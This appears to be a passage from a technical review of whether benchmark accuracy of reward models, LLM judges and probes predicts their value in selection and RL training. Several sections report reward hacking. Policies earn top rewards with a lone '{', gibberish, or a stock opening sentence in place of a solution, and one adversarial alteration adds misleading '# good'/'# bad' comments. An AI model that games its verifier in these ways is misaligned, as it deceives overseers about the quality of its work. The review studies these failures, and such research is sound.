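FutureProof was negative for every judge, but this is weak evidence that training on old responses causes the loss. Before any training as judges, the same three models also scored 2.7 to 4.7 points lower on the strong models' DeepScaleR responses. Their mean loss was 3.5 points, almost the same as the trained judges' 3.6. The comparison is rough, since a one-point loss may not mean the same at 30% accuracy as at 60%, but it suggests that the strong test set is harder.

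*Variation in Verification* (2025) finds a much larger effect of this kind. It pairs 15 verifiers with 15 models that write solutions. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the incorrect solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. The writer's strength had a fairly mild effect on how often verifiers recognized correct solutions. One likely reason for the gap in rejection rates is that stronger models make fewer simple calculation errors and more subtle reasoning errors, a pattern the paper cites from earlier work. A developer who tests a verifier on a weak model's mistakes could therefore greatly overestimate how many of a strong model's mistakes it will catch.

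RefreshAdvantage is cleaner evidence than FutureProof because both judges receive the same pairs, so the difficulty of the test cancels out. It was positive in all 15 comparisons. It still combines two effects, because strong models' responses may be better training material whatever the test. Suppose that switching to them adds $g$ points on any test, and that a match between training and test responses is worth $m$ points. Then

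$$\text{RefreshAdvantage} = g + m, \qquad \text{BackCompatibility} = g - m$$

The means in the table give $m = 2.6$ and $g = 1.5$ on DeepScaleR, and $m = 1.0$ and $g = 1.7$ on MMLU-Pro. If a match is worth the same on both tests, as this simple model assumes, matching accounts for nearly two thirds of the retraining gain on DeepScaleR and just over a third on MMLU-Pro.

Part of the benefit of training a judge on new models' responses could come from their length. Singh and colleagues instruct the judge to ignore length, but they neither report nor control for the lengths of the responses. If the gap in length between correct and incorrect responses is different for strong models, a judge trained on weak models' responses would have learned the wrong relation between length and correctness. The experiment shows that retraining on new models' responses helps, but not whether the judge benefits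 from their style, length or kinds of mistakes.

### Continual training and familiar questions

Retraining from scratch takes a lot of compute, so Singh and colleagues also tried continual training. They further trained the judges that had been trained with DPO on weak models' responses, this time using strong models' responses. The table shows the judges' accuracy on new DeepScaleR questions.

| Judge | Responses in the test | Trained on weak | Weak, then strong | Trained on strong |
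|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Weak | 39.4% | 40.1% | 39.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Strong | 33.9% | 37.2% | 40.9% |
| Ministral-8B | Weak | 56.4% | 55.3% | 57.2% |
| Ministral-8B | Strong | 54.9% | 54.8% | 59.2% |
| Mistral-24B | Weak | 68.6% | 66.8% | 66.3% |
| Mistral-24B | Strong | 65.4% | 66.1% | 69.7% |

On strong models' responses, retraining from scratch is about 4 points better than continual training for all three judges. Only Llama gained much from continual training. These scores don't support the paper's conclusion that continual training largely removes the benefit of retraining from scratch for the two Mistral-family judges.

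The results look better on FutureProof. Ministral-8B's score improved from −1.6 to −0.4, but only because the judge became less accurate on weak models' responses while its accuracy on strong models' responses stayed the same. The comparison is slightly unfair to continual training, which had about 1,000 training steps on the new responses, whereas retraining from scratch had 2,800.

Familiar questions affected accuracy more than familiar responses did. Mistral-24B, trained with the combined method on strong models' responses, scored 81.3% on new responses to questions from its training data and 71.1% on new questions. The untrained model scored about 38% on both sets, so the new questions were not harder. The trained model had probably memorized some answers. A test set that reuses training questions can overstate accuracy by 10 points, even if its responses match those the verifier will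 grade in use.

### Changing the wording but not the ranking

New models write differently and make different mistakes. To isolate the effect of presentation, *reWordBench* alters the response pairs in *RewardBench* in 28 ways that should not change which response is better. Some alterations, such as paraphrases and typos, resemble ordinary variation. Others are closer to attacks, such as adding the comment "# bad" after every line of the correct program and "# good" after every line of the incorrect one.

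In the mathematics pairs, every correct solution happens to put its final answer in a LaTeX box, and every incorrect one puts it under the heading "# Answer". One alteration swaps the two formats, which can lower a reward model's accuracy from above 95% to 73%, although the mathematics and the length hardly change. A verifier that relied on the format alone would have fallen below 5%, so the content still mattered more than the format. Of the seven reward models that output scores directly, the most accurate one on the original pairs lost first place after 18 of the 28 alterations.

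The researchers then trained a reward model to give similar scores to a response $y$ and its paraphrase $\tilde{y}$. If $s$ is the human score and $r$ the model's score for a response to the prompt $x$, the training minimizes the average of

$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde{y})\big)^2$$

The second term, weighted by $\alpha = 10$, penalizes any change in score caused by the paraphrase. The table compares this model with one trained without the penalty.

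| Part of the benchmark | Original pairs, standard / with penalty | Altered pairs, standard / with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% / 90.5% | 78.3% / 82.6% |
| Harder chat | 70.6% / 66.4% | 54.1% / 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% / 78.9% | 75.3% / 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% / 84.9% | 65.9% / 69.1% |

Training on paraphrases alone also helped with other alterations, such as typos and changed formats. Accuracy on the altered pairs rose by 3 to 4 points in three of the four parts and fell by 2 points in the fourth, safety. This is a better measure than the accuracy gap between original and altered pairs, which also shrinks when accuracy on the original pairs falls. On harder chat, the gap shrank from 16.6 to 8.7 points, but about half of that came from lower accuracy on the original pairs. On safety, the gap shrank even though the model trained on paraphrases was worse on both kinds of pair.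 Some of the loss on the original pairs may be harmless, if the standard model was using shortcuts that worked only on those pairs.

The repair also had some practical value. When each of the two reward models was used to select a policy's responses or to train the policy, an LLM judge preferred the results from the repaired model in up to 59% of comparisons.

When responses were only paraphrased, the standard model lost 5 points on chat and reasoning, 7 on harder chat and 12 on safety. These losses are better estimates of the effect of an unfamiliar style than the averages over all 28 alterations, because the averages include changes few policies would make, such as writing "# bad" after their own correct code.

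### Raw reasoning traces

Most process reward models were trained on finished solutions with tidy steps. Raw reasoning traces are much less orderly, because the policy abandons approaches, backtracks and revises earlier assumptions. In *ReasonFlux-PRM*, Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether existing process reward models can still tell good traces from bad ones.

The researchers tested the process reward models indirectly. Each reward model scored 59,000 outputs from a Gemini reasoning model, and the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the 1,000 it scored highest. If the scores reflect the quality of the reasoning, the fine-tuned model should solve more problems. The test problems came from two years of AIME (an American mathematics competition), from the MATH500 collection and from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

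| How the 1,000 examples were chosen | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 16.7% | 20.0% | 68.4% | 34.8% |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 13.3% | 6.7% | 67.8% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 33.3% | 26.7% | 77.0% | 39.4% |
| Same model, finished solutions only | 36.7% | 26.7% | 77.8% | 40.9% |
| By people | 33.3% | 33.3% | 78.8% | 41.4% |

Selecting with Math-Shepherd was no better than selecting at random. Selecting with the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model was clearly better than random and close to human selection, so its scores are informative even on raw traces.

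Zou and colleagues attribute the remaining shortfall to the mismatch between traces and finished solutions. To check this, they had the Qwen model score only the finished solution that follows each trace. The results barely improved. Each year's AIME has 30 problems, so a gain of 3.4 points is one problem, and the gain on MATH500 is four problems. Across all four tests, the improvement is about eight problems out of 758, which could easily be chance. Finished solutions are also much shorter than traces, so even a large improvement would not have shown whether the cause was style or length.

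### Probes on unfamiliar tasks

Probes can lose far more performance than judges do when the outputs differ from their training data. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained over 2,000 probes to predict whether a language model's answers and summaries are correct. They kept each test set fixed and made the training data less and less like it.

Their measure, the prediction-rejection ratio, is based on how much the average quality of the remaining outputs improves as one discards those the probe rates least reliable. A perfect ranking scores 1, a random one scores 0, and one that is worse than random scores below 0. The table shows the results for the probe that held up best overall, a small neural network that reads the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

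| Training data | Tests with short answers | Tests with longer outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Many other datasets, same and different tasks | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| No training; uses the probability of the output | 0.57 | −0.01 |

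On short answers, the probe beat the untrained method in the last row only when its training data came from the same dataset as the test. Training on several datasets from a different task worked better than training on one dataset from the same task, so variety in the training data seems to matter as much as similarity of task.

On longer outputs, almost any change of training data reduced the score to near zero. Linear probes trained on each dataset separately could still predict correctness, so the activations still contained information about it. But the relation between the activations and correctness changed from one dataset to another, so the weights learned on one were wrong for another.

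Length may not be the cause of this collapse. Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that response length, task, subject and difficulty change together in their tests. The size of the drop also depends on how outputs are labelled. The quality scores in the table come from AlignScore, a small model that estimates factual consistency. When an LLM judge supplied the scores for the test instead, the probe trained on many other datasets kept 42% of its original performance on longer outputs, up from 9% with AlignScore.

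Some design choices matter more when the test data differ from the training data. Averaged over two language models, probes on the middle layer scored 0.58 on familiar data and probes on the last layer scored 0.52. After training on a different task, the middle-layer probes scored 0.25 and the last-layer probes scored −0.05. A developer who tested only on familiar data would have little reason to prefer the middle layer.

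*DRIFT* (2026) reports much better transfer for a detector of untruthful answers that reads one layer of Qwen-2.5-7B. When the detector was trained on one of four datasets, its AUC on the others was mostly between 0.75 and 0.93. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since the measures and datasets differ. Stacey and colleagues surveyed earlier work and found no two papers that tested the same combination of shifted datasets.

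Transfer also depends on what the probe has to predict. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) had models write programs and then judge them with a one-word verdict. Some probes predicted whether the program was correct, and others predicted whether the model's verdict was right. The table gives the AUC of linear probes on Qwen3-Coder-30B for LiveCodeBench (algorithmic puzzles) and BigCodeBench (practical tasks that use software libraries).

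| What the probe predicts | Test | Trained on the same benchmark | Trained on the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program is correct | LiveCodeBench | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Program is correct | BigCodeBench | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Verdict is right | LiveCodeBench | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Verdict is right | BigCodeBench | 0.64 | 0.48 |

The program probe trained on LiveCodeBench has an AUC of 0.84 there and 0.66 on BigCodeBench. Most of that drop is due to BigCodeBench being harder, since a probe trained on it reaches only 0.69. The verdict probes drop to chance when transferred in either direction between the two benchmarks.

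The probes for program correctness transfer largely because they detect problems the model tends to fail. They are much worse at telling correct from incorrect programs for the same problem. When Campos and colleagues changed the programming language instead of the benchmark, every method had a within-problem AUC between 0.58 and 0.64. Such a probe can indicate which problems need extra checking but is little use for best-of-N selection.

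When the programming language changed, the ordinary probe's AUC for verdicts fell from 0.76 to 0.67. The AUC of a probe restricted to the small part of the activations that controls the model's verdict fell less, from 0.76 to 0.73. This advantage did not appear consistently on a second model, gpt-oss-20b.

### Which changes cost most

The measures differ too much for an exact ranking, but the largest losses occur when the task or the standard of correctness changes along with the text. Probes moved to another task can lose nearly all their predictive power, and a reward model trained on GPT-4's preferences was 12 points worse at predicting human preferences than one trained on human preferences. When the task stays the same, paraphrasing lowers performance by 5 to 12 points, and a judge trained on older models' responses loses up to 8. Subtler mistakes by stronger policies can reduce performance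 more than either, and they affect even verifiers with no special training.

Verifiers transfer best when their training data are varied or come from stronger models than the test responses do. Judges trained on strong models' responses lost at most about 3 points on weak models' responses, and some gained. None of the experiments that changed the source of the responses also held their length fixed, so it is unknown how much of these losses is due to length.

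## Do benchmark scores predict how well a verifier works in training and selection?

Benchmark scores predict fairly well how a verifier performs in best-of-N selection, but are much worse at predicting how good a policy becomes when it trains on the verifier's scores. Selection and training both favor responses that the verifier overrates, so in use it judges a different mix of responses from the one in its test set, even if the test set matched the policy's responses perfectly at the start.

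### Selection picks out the verifier's errors

Suppose a verifier's score is the true quality of a response plus an error, where the two are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. The error of a randomly drawn response is zero on average. But the highest-scoring of 16 responses scores about 2.5 points above the average, and half of that is error. Selection still helps because the other half is real quality.

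Rare but large scoring errors can harm selection more than they lower accuracy on a test set. Suppose one response in 1,000 is worthless but gets the highest possible score. Test accuracy hardly changes, but best-of-16 selection picks a worthless response for 1.6% of prompts, and best-of-1,024 for 64%.

Selecting one of N responses from an unchanged policy can make any kind of response at most N times as common. If a flaw doesn't occur in 1,000 test responses from that policy, it probably affects less than 0.3% of the policy's responses (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). If that holds, the flaw can affect at most 4.8% of the responses selected from 16 candidates.

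### Training moves the policy further

In reinforcement learning, the policy changes after each round of scoring and then writes new responses, so the shift can build up. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the initial policy. They measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical policies and grows as they differ. If the penalty has weight $\lambda$, the policy with the best balance of reward and penalty is

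$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the initial policy and $r$ the verifier's score. Take two responses that were equally likely at the start. With $\lambda = 0.05$, the one that scores a point higher becomes $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, times as likely as the other. Training normally stops long before the policy gets that far, but nothing limits the change to a factor of 16.

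Training or selection with a verifier can make responses longer or shorter. A verifier that gives higher scores to wordy steps, like the process reward models in *CoLD*, encourages longer responses. One that checks only for mistakes may give its highest score to a response too short to contain any.

### From reward modeling to overoptimization

The idea that a verifier has to keep up with the policy is older than today's language models. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues proposed training a reward model on a user's feedback while training an agent on the reward model's scores. The user would keep giving feedback on the agent's newest behavior. They also warned that some standard automatic measures, such as BLEU scores for translation, produce degenerate results when a system optimizes them directly.

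Later experiments mostly keep the reward model fixed while the policy changes. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a "gold-standard" reward model replaced human judges and labelled the data for training a second reward model, the proxy. The researchers optimized policies against the fixed proxy and tracked the gold-standard score. Overoptimization occurs when the proxy's score keeps rising but the gold-standard score falls.

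For reinforcement learning, the gold-standard score follows a simple curve. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gain is

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the size of the reward model and its training data. The curve rises at first, peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and then falls.

Two reward models can produce similar gains early on this curve and very different gains later. Suppose both have $\alpha = 2$, but $\beta$ is 1 for the first and 0.5 for the second. At $d = 1$, both have produced a gain of 2. At $d = 7.4$, the first has lost its entire gain, while the second has reached a gain of 7.4 and is still improving. A comparison on responses close to the initial policy's would not distinguish them.

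In the 2022 experiments, the KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance from the initial policy, but it did not measurably improve the gold-standard score at that distance.

Correcting for length also failed to remove overoptimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which studied DPO and similar methods. The same curve fitted how often GPT-4 preferred the trained policy's responses. The length correction changed the trade-off but may have made overoptimization worse. Length was therefore only part of the problem, though smaller models relied on it more heavily.

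*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) adds the amount of training data. Its experiments use a gold-standard reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. With $M$ comparisons in the proxy's training data and a KL divergence of $K$, performance grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

Beyond a certain distance, moving the policy further gains nothing unless the proxy is trained on more data. Doubling that distance requires squaring the number of comparisons, for example from 10,000 to 100 million.

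### RewardBench 2 in selection and training

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to *RewardBench*. It contains 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factuality, mathematics and safety. About 70% are previously unpublished prompts from real users. In most areas, the verifier has to pick the one good response from four, so guessing gives 25% accuracy.

Benchmark scores were also compared with performance in selection, using 16 responses per prompt from one policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, on seven sets of tasks. For each prompt, each of 113 reward models picked the response it scored highest. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the average quality of its picks was 0.87.

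The correlation of 0.87 depends on the choice of policy and may not hold when a developer selects among a stronger policy's responses. Malik and colleagues also tried stronger policies, but so many of the 16 responses were already correct that the choice of reward model made less difference. They kept the weaker policy because it separated the reward models better.

They then used 17 reward models to train the same policy with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine sets of tasks before training. In the table, "Tulu" and "Skywork" under preference data are two collections of response pairs. Tulu uses the same prompts as the policy's training.

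| Reward model built from | Preference data | Benchmark | Best-of-16 | Policy after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu (nine models) | Tulu, with or without Skywork | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu | Tulu, flipped labels | 42.0 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| Tulu | Tulu, flipped labels | 21.9 | 39.7 | 54.2 |
| Tulu | Tulu, flipped labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Llama Instruct | Both | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
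| Llama Instruct | Both | 71.9 | 55.7 | 55.8 |
| Llama Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tulu | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu | Skywork | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score was also the best at selection, but training with it raised the policy's score only from 54.1 to 54.5. Training with a reward model that scored only 55.6 on the benchmark produced the best policy, which scored 60.7.

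Across all 17 reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and the trained policy's performance is 0.72. This depends entirely on three models that Malik and colleagues deliberately spoiled by flipping labels. Without them the correlation is −0.72, although the negative sign reflects which reward models were included and shouldn't be generalized. For training, the benchmark can therefore be used to rule out a very bad reward model, but it didn't help to choose among the usable ones. For selection, the correlation is 0.92 with the spoiled models and 0.66 without them.

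Malik and colleagues call the Llama-based reward models "off policy" because they descend from a different fine-tuned model than the policy. The two lineages are still related, since Llama Instruct and Tulu both start from Llama 3.1 8B. One of the paper's tables also labels the two reward models trained only on Skywork data "off policy", although these descend from Tulu and differ only in their training prompts. The term doesn't refer to the length of responses or to whether the benchmark's responses resemble the policy's, and all 17 reward models were scored on the same benchmark.

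One comparison isolates the effect of lineage fairly well, because its three reward models, one based on Llama and two on Tulu, had the same preference data, learning rate and number of passes through the data. The Llama-based model scored higher on the benchmark, at 69.4 against 59.1 and 60.0 for the Tulu-based ones. But the policy trained with it scored lower, at 56.4 against 60.3 and 59.5. The gap between the policies persisted when Malik and colleagues weakened the KL penalty.

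The effect of the training prompts is less clear. The two Skywork-only reward models produced worse policies than the nine in the first row, but they were also worse at selection than most of those nine, so they may have been weaker models despite their good benchmark scores.

*RM-Bench* and the original *RewardBench* would have been equally misleading guides, since the three Llama-based reward models also scored higher on both than all those built from Tulu.

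### A more accurate verifier that failed in training

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, compared fixed rules with learned verifiers in mathematics. They collected 8,000 responses and used GPT-4o to label whether each final answer matched the answer key. Its labels agreed closely with those of human annotators.

When the rules accepted an answer, they were right more than 99% of the time. But they rejected many correct answers in unexpected formats, and they rejected more when a stronger policy wrote the responses. The researchers therefore had a language model check every answer that the rules rejected. On the Skywork-OR1 dataset, a model-based verifier raised recall from 84% to 92%.

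They then trained a policy, Qwen2.5-7B, with different verifiers. The table gives the added language model's precision and recall on responses that the rules did not accept, and the policy's best average score on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Verifier | Precision | Recall | Policy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | – | – | 55.0 |
| Rules and R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 68% | 49% | 57.3 |
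| Rules and the same model, fine-tuned to verify | 73% | 62% | 55.6 |

Adding the language model improved the policy by 2.3 points. Fine-tuning the language model made it more accurate in the static test, but most of the policy's improvement disappeared.

Huang and colleagues found the cause by comparing the training reward with an independent check. At each checkpoint, they had GPT-4o judge sampled responses to 1,000 training problems. With the rules alone or the original language model, the reward stayed close to GPT-4o's verdicts. With the fine-tuned verifier, the reward suddenly rose after about 450 training steps, and the share of answers that GPT-4o accepted later fell steeply. In what researchers call reward hacking, the policy had learned to answer with a single character such as "{" or with long stretches of gibberish, which the verifier accepted as correct.

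Some of these answers are far shorter than normal, and others are far longer. A static test built from ordinary solution attempts would contain few of them, whatever the average length of its answers.

Huang and colleagues later tested such tricks. Fine-tuning had made the verifier more likely to accept an empty symbol (from 24% to 30% of attempts) or an answer with a misleading introduction (from 22% to 35%). It had made the verifier less likely to accept gibberish (from 21% to 11%), but the policy still found that trick. The original model was also easy to fool, yet the policy never exploited it during training. The researchers suspect that their policy wasn't strong enough to find the original model's weaknesses. If so, a verifier that isn't exploited by one policy may still be exploited by a stronger one.

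A verifier can be more accurate without having this weakness. Another fine-tuned verifier, xVerify-3B, had 90% precision and 78% recall, and the tricks in the paper's main results fooled it at most 1.1% of the time. When Huang and colleagues used it in training, its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment. It gives a verdict without writing out its reasoning, so a misleading answer has less to influence.

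### Near-perfect rewards for wrong answers

Process reward models can fail even more completely. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained a small policy on competition problems, using only a process reward model's scores as the reward. With one reward model, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 on a scale of 0 to 1, but the share of correct answers never exceeded about 4%. With another, the average reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps, while the share of correct answers fell to 0%.

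The policy had only 1.5 billion parameters and could solve very few of these problems to begin with, so it had little skill to lose. Its reward rose a lot, but its answers did not improve.

The policy stopped solving problems and earned a perfect reward by answering every one with the sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The reward model was trained to find wrong steps, and a response's score was the lowest score among its steps. A single sentence without mathematics contains no wrong step, so it received a perfect score. A test set of complete solutions gives almost no information about how the reward model scores such a response.

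With the other reward model, the policy wrote elaborate but faulty solutions. Tiwari and colleagues had a language model reword them without changing the mathematics, and the average reward fell from 0.64 to 0.47. The initial policy's average was 0.25, so about 43% of the gain came from style.

A static test had shown little sign of this, since rewording ordinary solutions changed the average score by at most 0.04. The comparison is imperfect, because the static test used a 7-billion-parameter version of the reward model and the training run used one with 1.5 billion. Still, a stylistic bias that barely changes the scores of ordinary solutions can have a large effect after training has searched for the wording that the verifier scores highest.

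### Comparing accuracy with trained policies

The most direct way to validate a benchmark is to train policies with many verifiers and have people compare the results. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, did this for Preference Proxy Evaluations, a benchmark built from human preferences and from tasks with checkable answers. They calculated 12 measures in 12 domains and compared them with how people on a large crowdsourcing platform voted on the trained policies.

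Frick and colleagues' training method limits what their comparison can establish. They trained the policies with DPO on a fixed set of responses, as Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *R-Align*. A policy trained this way gets no reward for new responses, so it has less opportunity to find the verifier's weaknesses than a policy trained with PPO.

Lai and colleagues found that two LLM judges with nearly equal benchmark scores had very different effects when used to train policies with reinforcement learning. The judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, differed by less than one point on each of three benchmarks, including *RewardBench 2*. The reward rose steadily with both, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B improved at first and then collapsed.

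The two judges differed in how often their reasons were sound. Lai and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to compare each judge's explanation with a reference explanation. Among RRM-32B's correct verdicts, 37% to 62% had unsound reasons, depending on the benchmark, compared with 20% to 40% for Qwen3-14B. For example, a judge might prefer the right response because it has bullet points, and a policy trained with that judge can learn to add bullet points.

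Lai and colleagues found that judges' accuracy had a correlation of 0.22 to 0.38 with the performance of the policies trained with them. The correlation was 0.92 to 0.96 when a verdict counted as correct only if its reasons were also sound. These figures seem to come from seven judges. Without RRM-32B, whose policy collapsed, the correlations calculated from the published scores are 0.65 to 0.81 for ordinary accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter measure. That one policy therefore accounts for much of the contrast. The researchers were also testing their own measure.

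In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison with 13 reward models and four policies. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. As in the 2022 experiments, they used another reward model in place of the true reward.

Their theory gives a reason why accuracy can be such a poor guide. In a simplified setting, training changes the log-odds of a response $y$ at a rate proportional to

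$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is its current probability and $\bar r$ the policy's average reward. An error on a response that the policy almost never writes therefore has little effect at first. Nor does it usually matter exactly how far below average a bad response scores.

Some verifier errors even speed up training. Suppose the best response deserves a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. If the policy is initially much more likely to write the mediocre response than the best one, it first learns to write the mediocre one almost every time and then takes very long to switch to the best. A verifier that wrongly gives the mediocre response −1 is less accurate but trains the policy faster. Shang and colleagues built a measure that does not penalize some of the harmless errors. It usually predicted the outcome better than ordinary accuracy did, but its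 correlation with the outcome also stayed below 0.4.

Other results are more favorable to static tests. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its scores track both best-of-N and PPO results much more closely than other benchmarks do. In simulated robot tasks, *RoboReward* (2026) found that a reward model's accuracy on held-out recordings correlated strongly with the performance of the trained robot policy. A robot in a simulator can't write arbitrary text for the verifier to read, which may leave it fewer ways to exploit the verifier's errors.

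Kim and colleagues reported a high correlation for RewardMATH, but it is mainly evidence about best-of-N selection. The data on *RM-Bench* and trained policies were too few to show whether benchmark scores also predict how well a verifier works in training.

### Matching the policy at the start of training

Even when a test set matches the initial policy's responses in length, style and difficulty, a verifier's accuracy on it can be a poor predictor of its accuracy after the policy is trained. If the verifier that gives top scores to one worthless response in 1,000 judges all the others correctly, its accuracy on the initial policy's responses is 99.9%. That accuracy falls to zero if the policy learns to write only the worthless kind, even though the verifier's accuracy on each kind of response hasn't changed.

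Malik and colleagues come close to showing this with real models. Their selection test used responses from the policy they later trained, before its training began. The three Llama-based reward models chose best among those responses, but two of them produced worse trained policies than a reward model with partly flipped labels, and the third only equalled it. Retraining a judge on newer models' responses, as Singh and colleagues did, helps with a policy that has already changed, but it can't correct in advance for what the next round of training will reward.

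Shang and colleagues tried a simple form of matching, giving each test example more weight if the initial policy was more likely to write its responses. This did not consistently improve predictions of training results. Weighting can't add responses that are missing from the test set, and the initial policy may almost never write the responses that matter late in training. Huang and colleagues could see their verifier fail because they collected new responses at every checkpoint and had a different model judge them.

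## How can the mismatch be measured?

A developer can measure most of the mismatch without labels by comparing the length and style of the test responses with those of a sample of the policy's current responses. The developer does need labels to find out whether the verifier is as accurate in use as it was on test responses of the same length.

### Comparing lengths

The sample should be a random draw from everything the verifier judges. For best-of-N selection, that means all N candidates, not only the winners. In training, it means responses from the latest policy, resampled as the policy changes. A few hundred responses are enough to start with. With 400, an estimated share of 60% has a 95% confidence interval of about ±5 percentage points.

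The developer then counts the tokens in both collections with the verifier's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The policy's tokenizer may split the same text differently, and the verifier's input limit is measured in the verifier's tokens. The count should cover the verifier's whole input before any truncation.

An average can hide a long tail, so it is better to compare the median and the 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles of length. Another useful figure is the share of responses in use that are longer than the test set's 95th percentile. If the lengths match, this share is 5%. In the invented example with verifiers A and B, it is 60%, because 5% of test responses and 60% of responses in use are long. A test set of 1,000 responses would then include only 50 long ones, even though most responses in use are long.

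### Two distances between length distributions

Let $F(z)$ be the share of responses with at most $z$ tokens. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest gap between the two curves:

$$D = \max_z \left| F_{\text{test}}(z) - F_{\text{use}}(z) \right|$$

In the invented example, 80% of test responses and 10% of responses in use are short, so $D$ is at least 0.70.

This distance does not reflect how far apart the lengths are. If every response in use is longer than every test response, $D$ is 1, whether the responses are twice as long or a hundred times as long. It is also insensitive to the tails. Sadhanala, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Higher-Order Kolmogorov-Smirnov Test*, explain that the gap between the two curves stays small in the tails because both must approach 0 at one end and 1 at the other. If 2% of responses grow from 1,000 to 100,000 tokens, $D$ changes by at most 0.02,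 but in the usual test on two samples of 1,000, a gap is significant only if it is at least about 0.06.

The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average amount by which the lengths in one distribution must change to turn it into the other. For a single quantity such as length, it compares quantiles, as Ramdas, García Trillos and Cuturi (2015), in *On Wasserstein Two Sample Testing and Related Families of Nonparametric Tests*, explain. If $Q(u)$ is the length that a share $u$ of responses does not exceed,

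$$W = \int_0^1 \left| Q_{\text{test}}(u) - Q_{\text{use}}(u) \right| du$$

If 2% of responses grow by 99,000 tokens and the rest stay the same, the Wasserstein distance $W$ is 1,980 tokens. $W$ is also 1,980 if every response grows by 1,980 tokens, which could lower accuracy by far more than the 2 points possible when only 2% of responses change. $W$ also counts growth from 200 to 2,200 tokens the same as growth from 20,000 to 22,000. Taking logarithms of the lengths first makes it compare ratios instead.

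Neither distance measures whether a mismatch is harmful. Even a $D$ of 1 is harmless if the verifier is equally accurate on both sets of responses. *Failing Loudly* (2018), a study of ways to detect dataset shift, treats detecting a shift and judging whether it is harmful as separate goals.

### A classifier that tells test responses from deployed ones

A single curve can't capture every aspect of style, so a more general method is to train a classifier to guess whether a response comes from the test set or from actual use. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) describe the procedure in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*. The developer takes equal numbers of responses from both collections, labels each by source, shuffles them and splits them into two parts. The developer then trains the classifier on one part and measures its accuracy on the other.

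If the two collections have the same distribution, the classifier's expected accuracy on $n$ held-out responses is 50%, with a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt{n})$. With 400 responses, the standard deviation is 2.5 percentage points, so an accuracy above about 54% is unlikely to be due to chance. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula, a classifier with a true accuracy of 55% would exceed this threshold 64% of the time. With 1,000 responses, it would exceed the corresponding threshold 94% of the time.

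Accuracy also gives a minimum size for the difference. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation*, use the method to compare road tests of driverless cars. They relate a classifier's true accuracy $a$ to the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the shares that two distributions give to any one set of cases:

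$$\text{TV} \ge 2a - 1$$

The best possible classifier reaches equality. An accuracy of 75% means that some kind of text differs in frequency by at least 50 percentage points between test and use. In the invented example, a classifier that knows only the length bin can reach 85% by guessing "test" for short responses and "use" for the others. This gives 0.70, the same as the earlier limit on the composition term.

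Lu and colleagues compared recordings made with the same driving software. A classifier was 53% accurate at telling apart recordings from two different weeks and 66.5% accurate at telling apart recordings from two regions, so the regions differed much more than the weeks did. A p-value may not show how much larger one difference is than another. In their simulations, a small local difference and a large overall one both had a p-value of 0.012, the lowest their procedure could produce, but the classifier's accuracy was 53% for the small difference and 65% for the large one.

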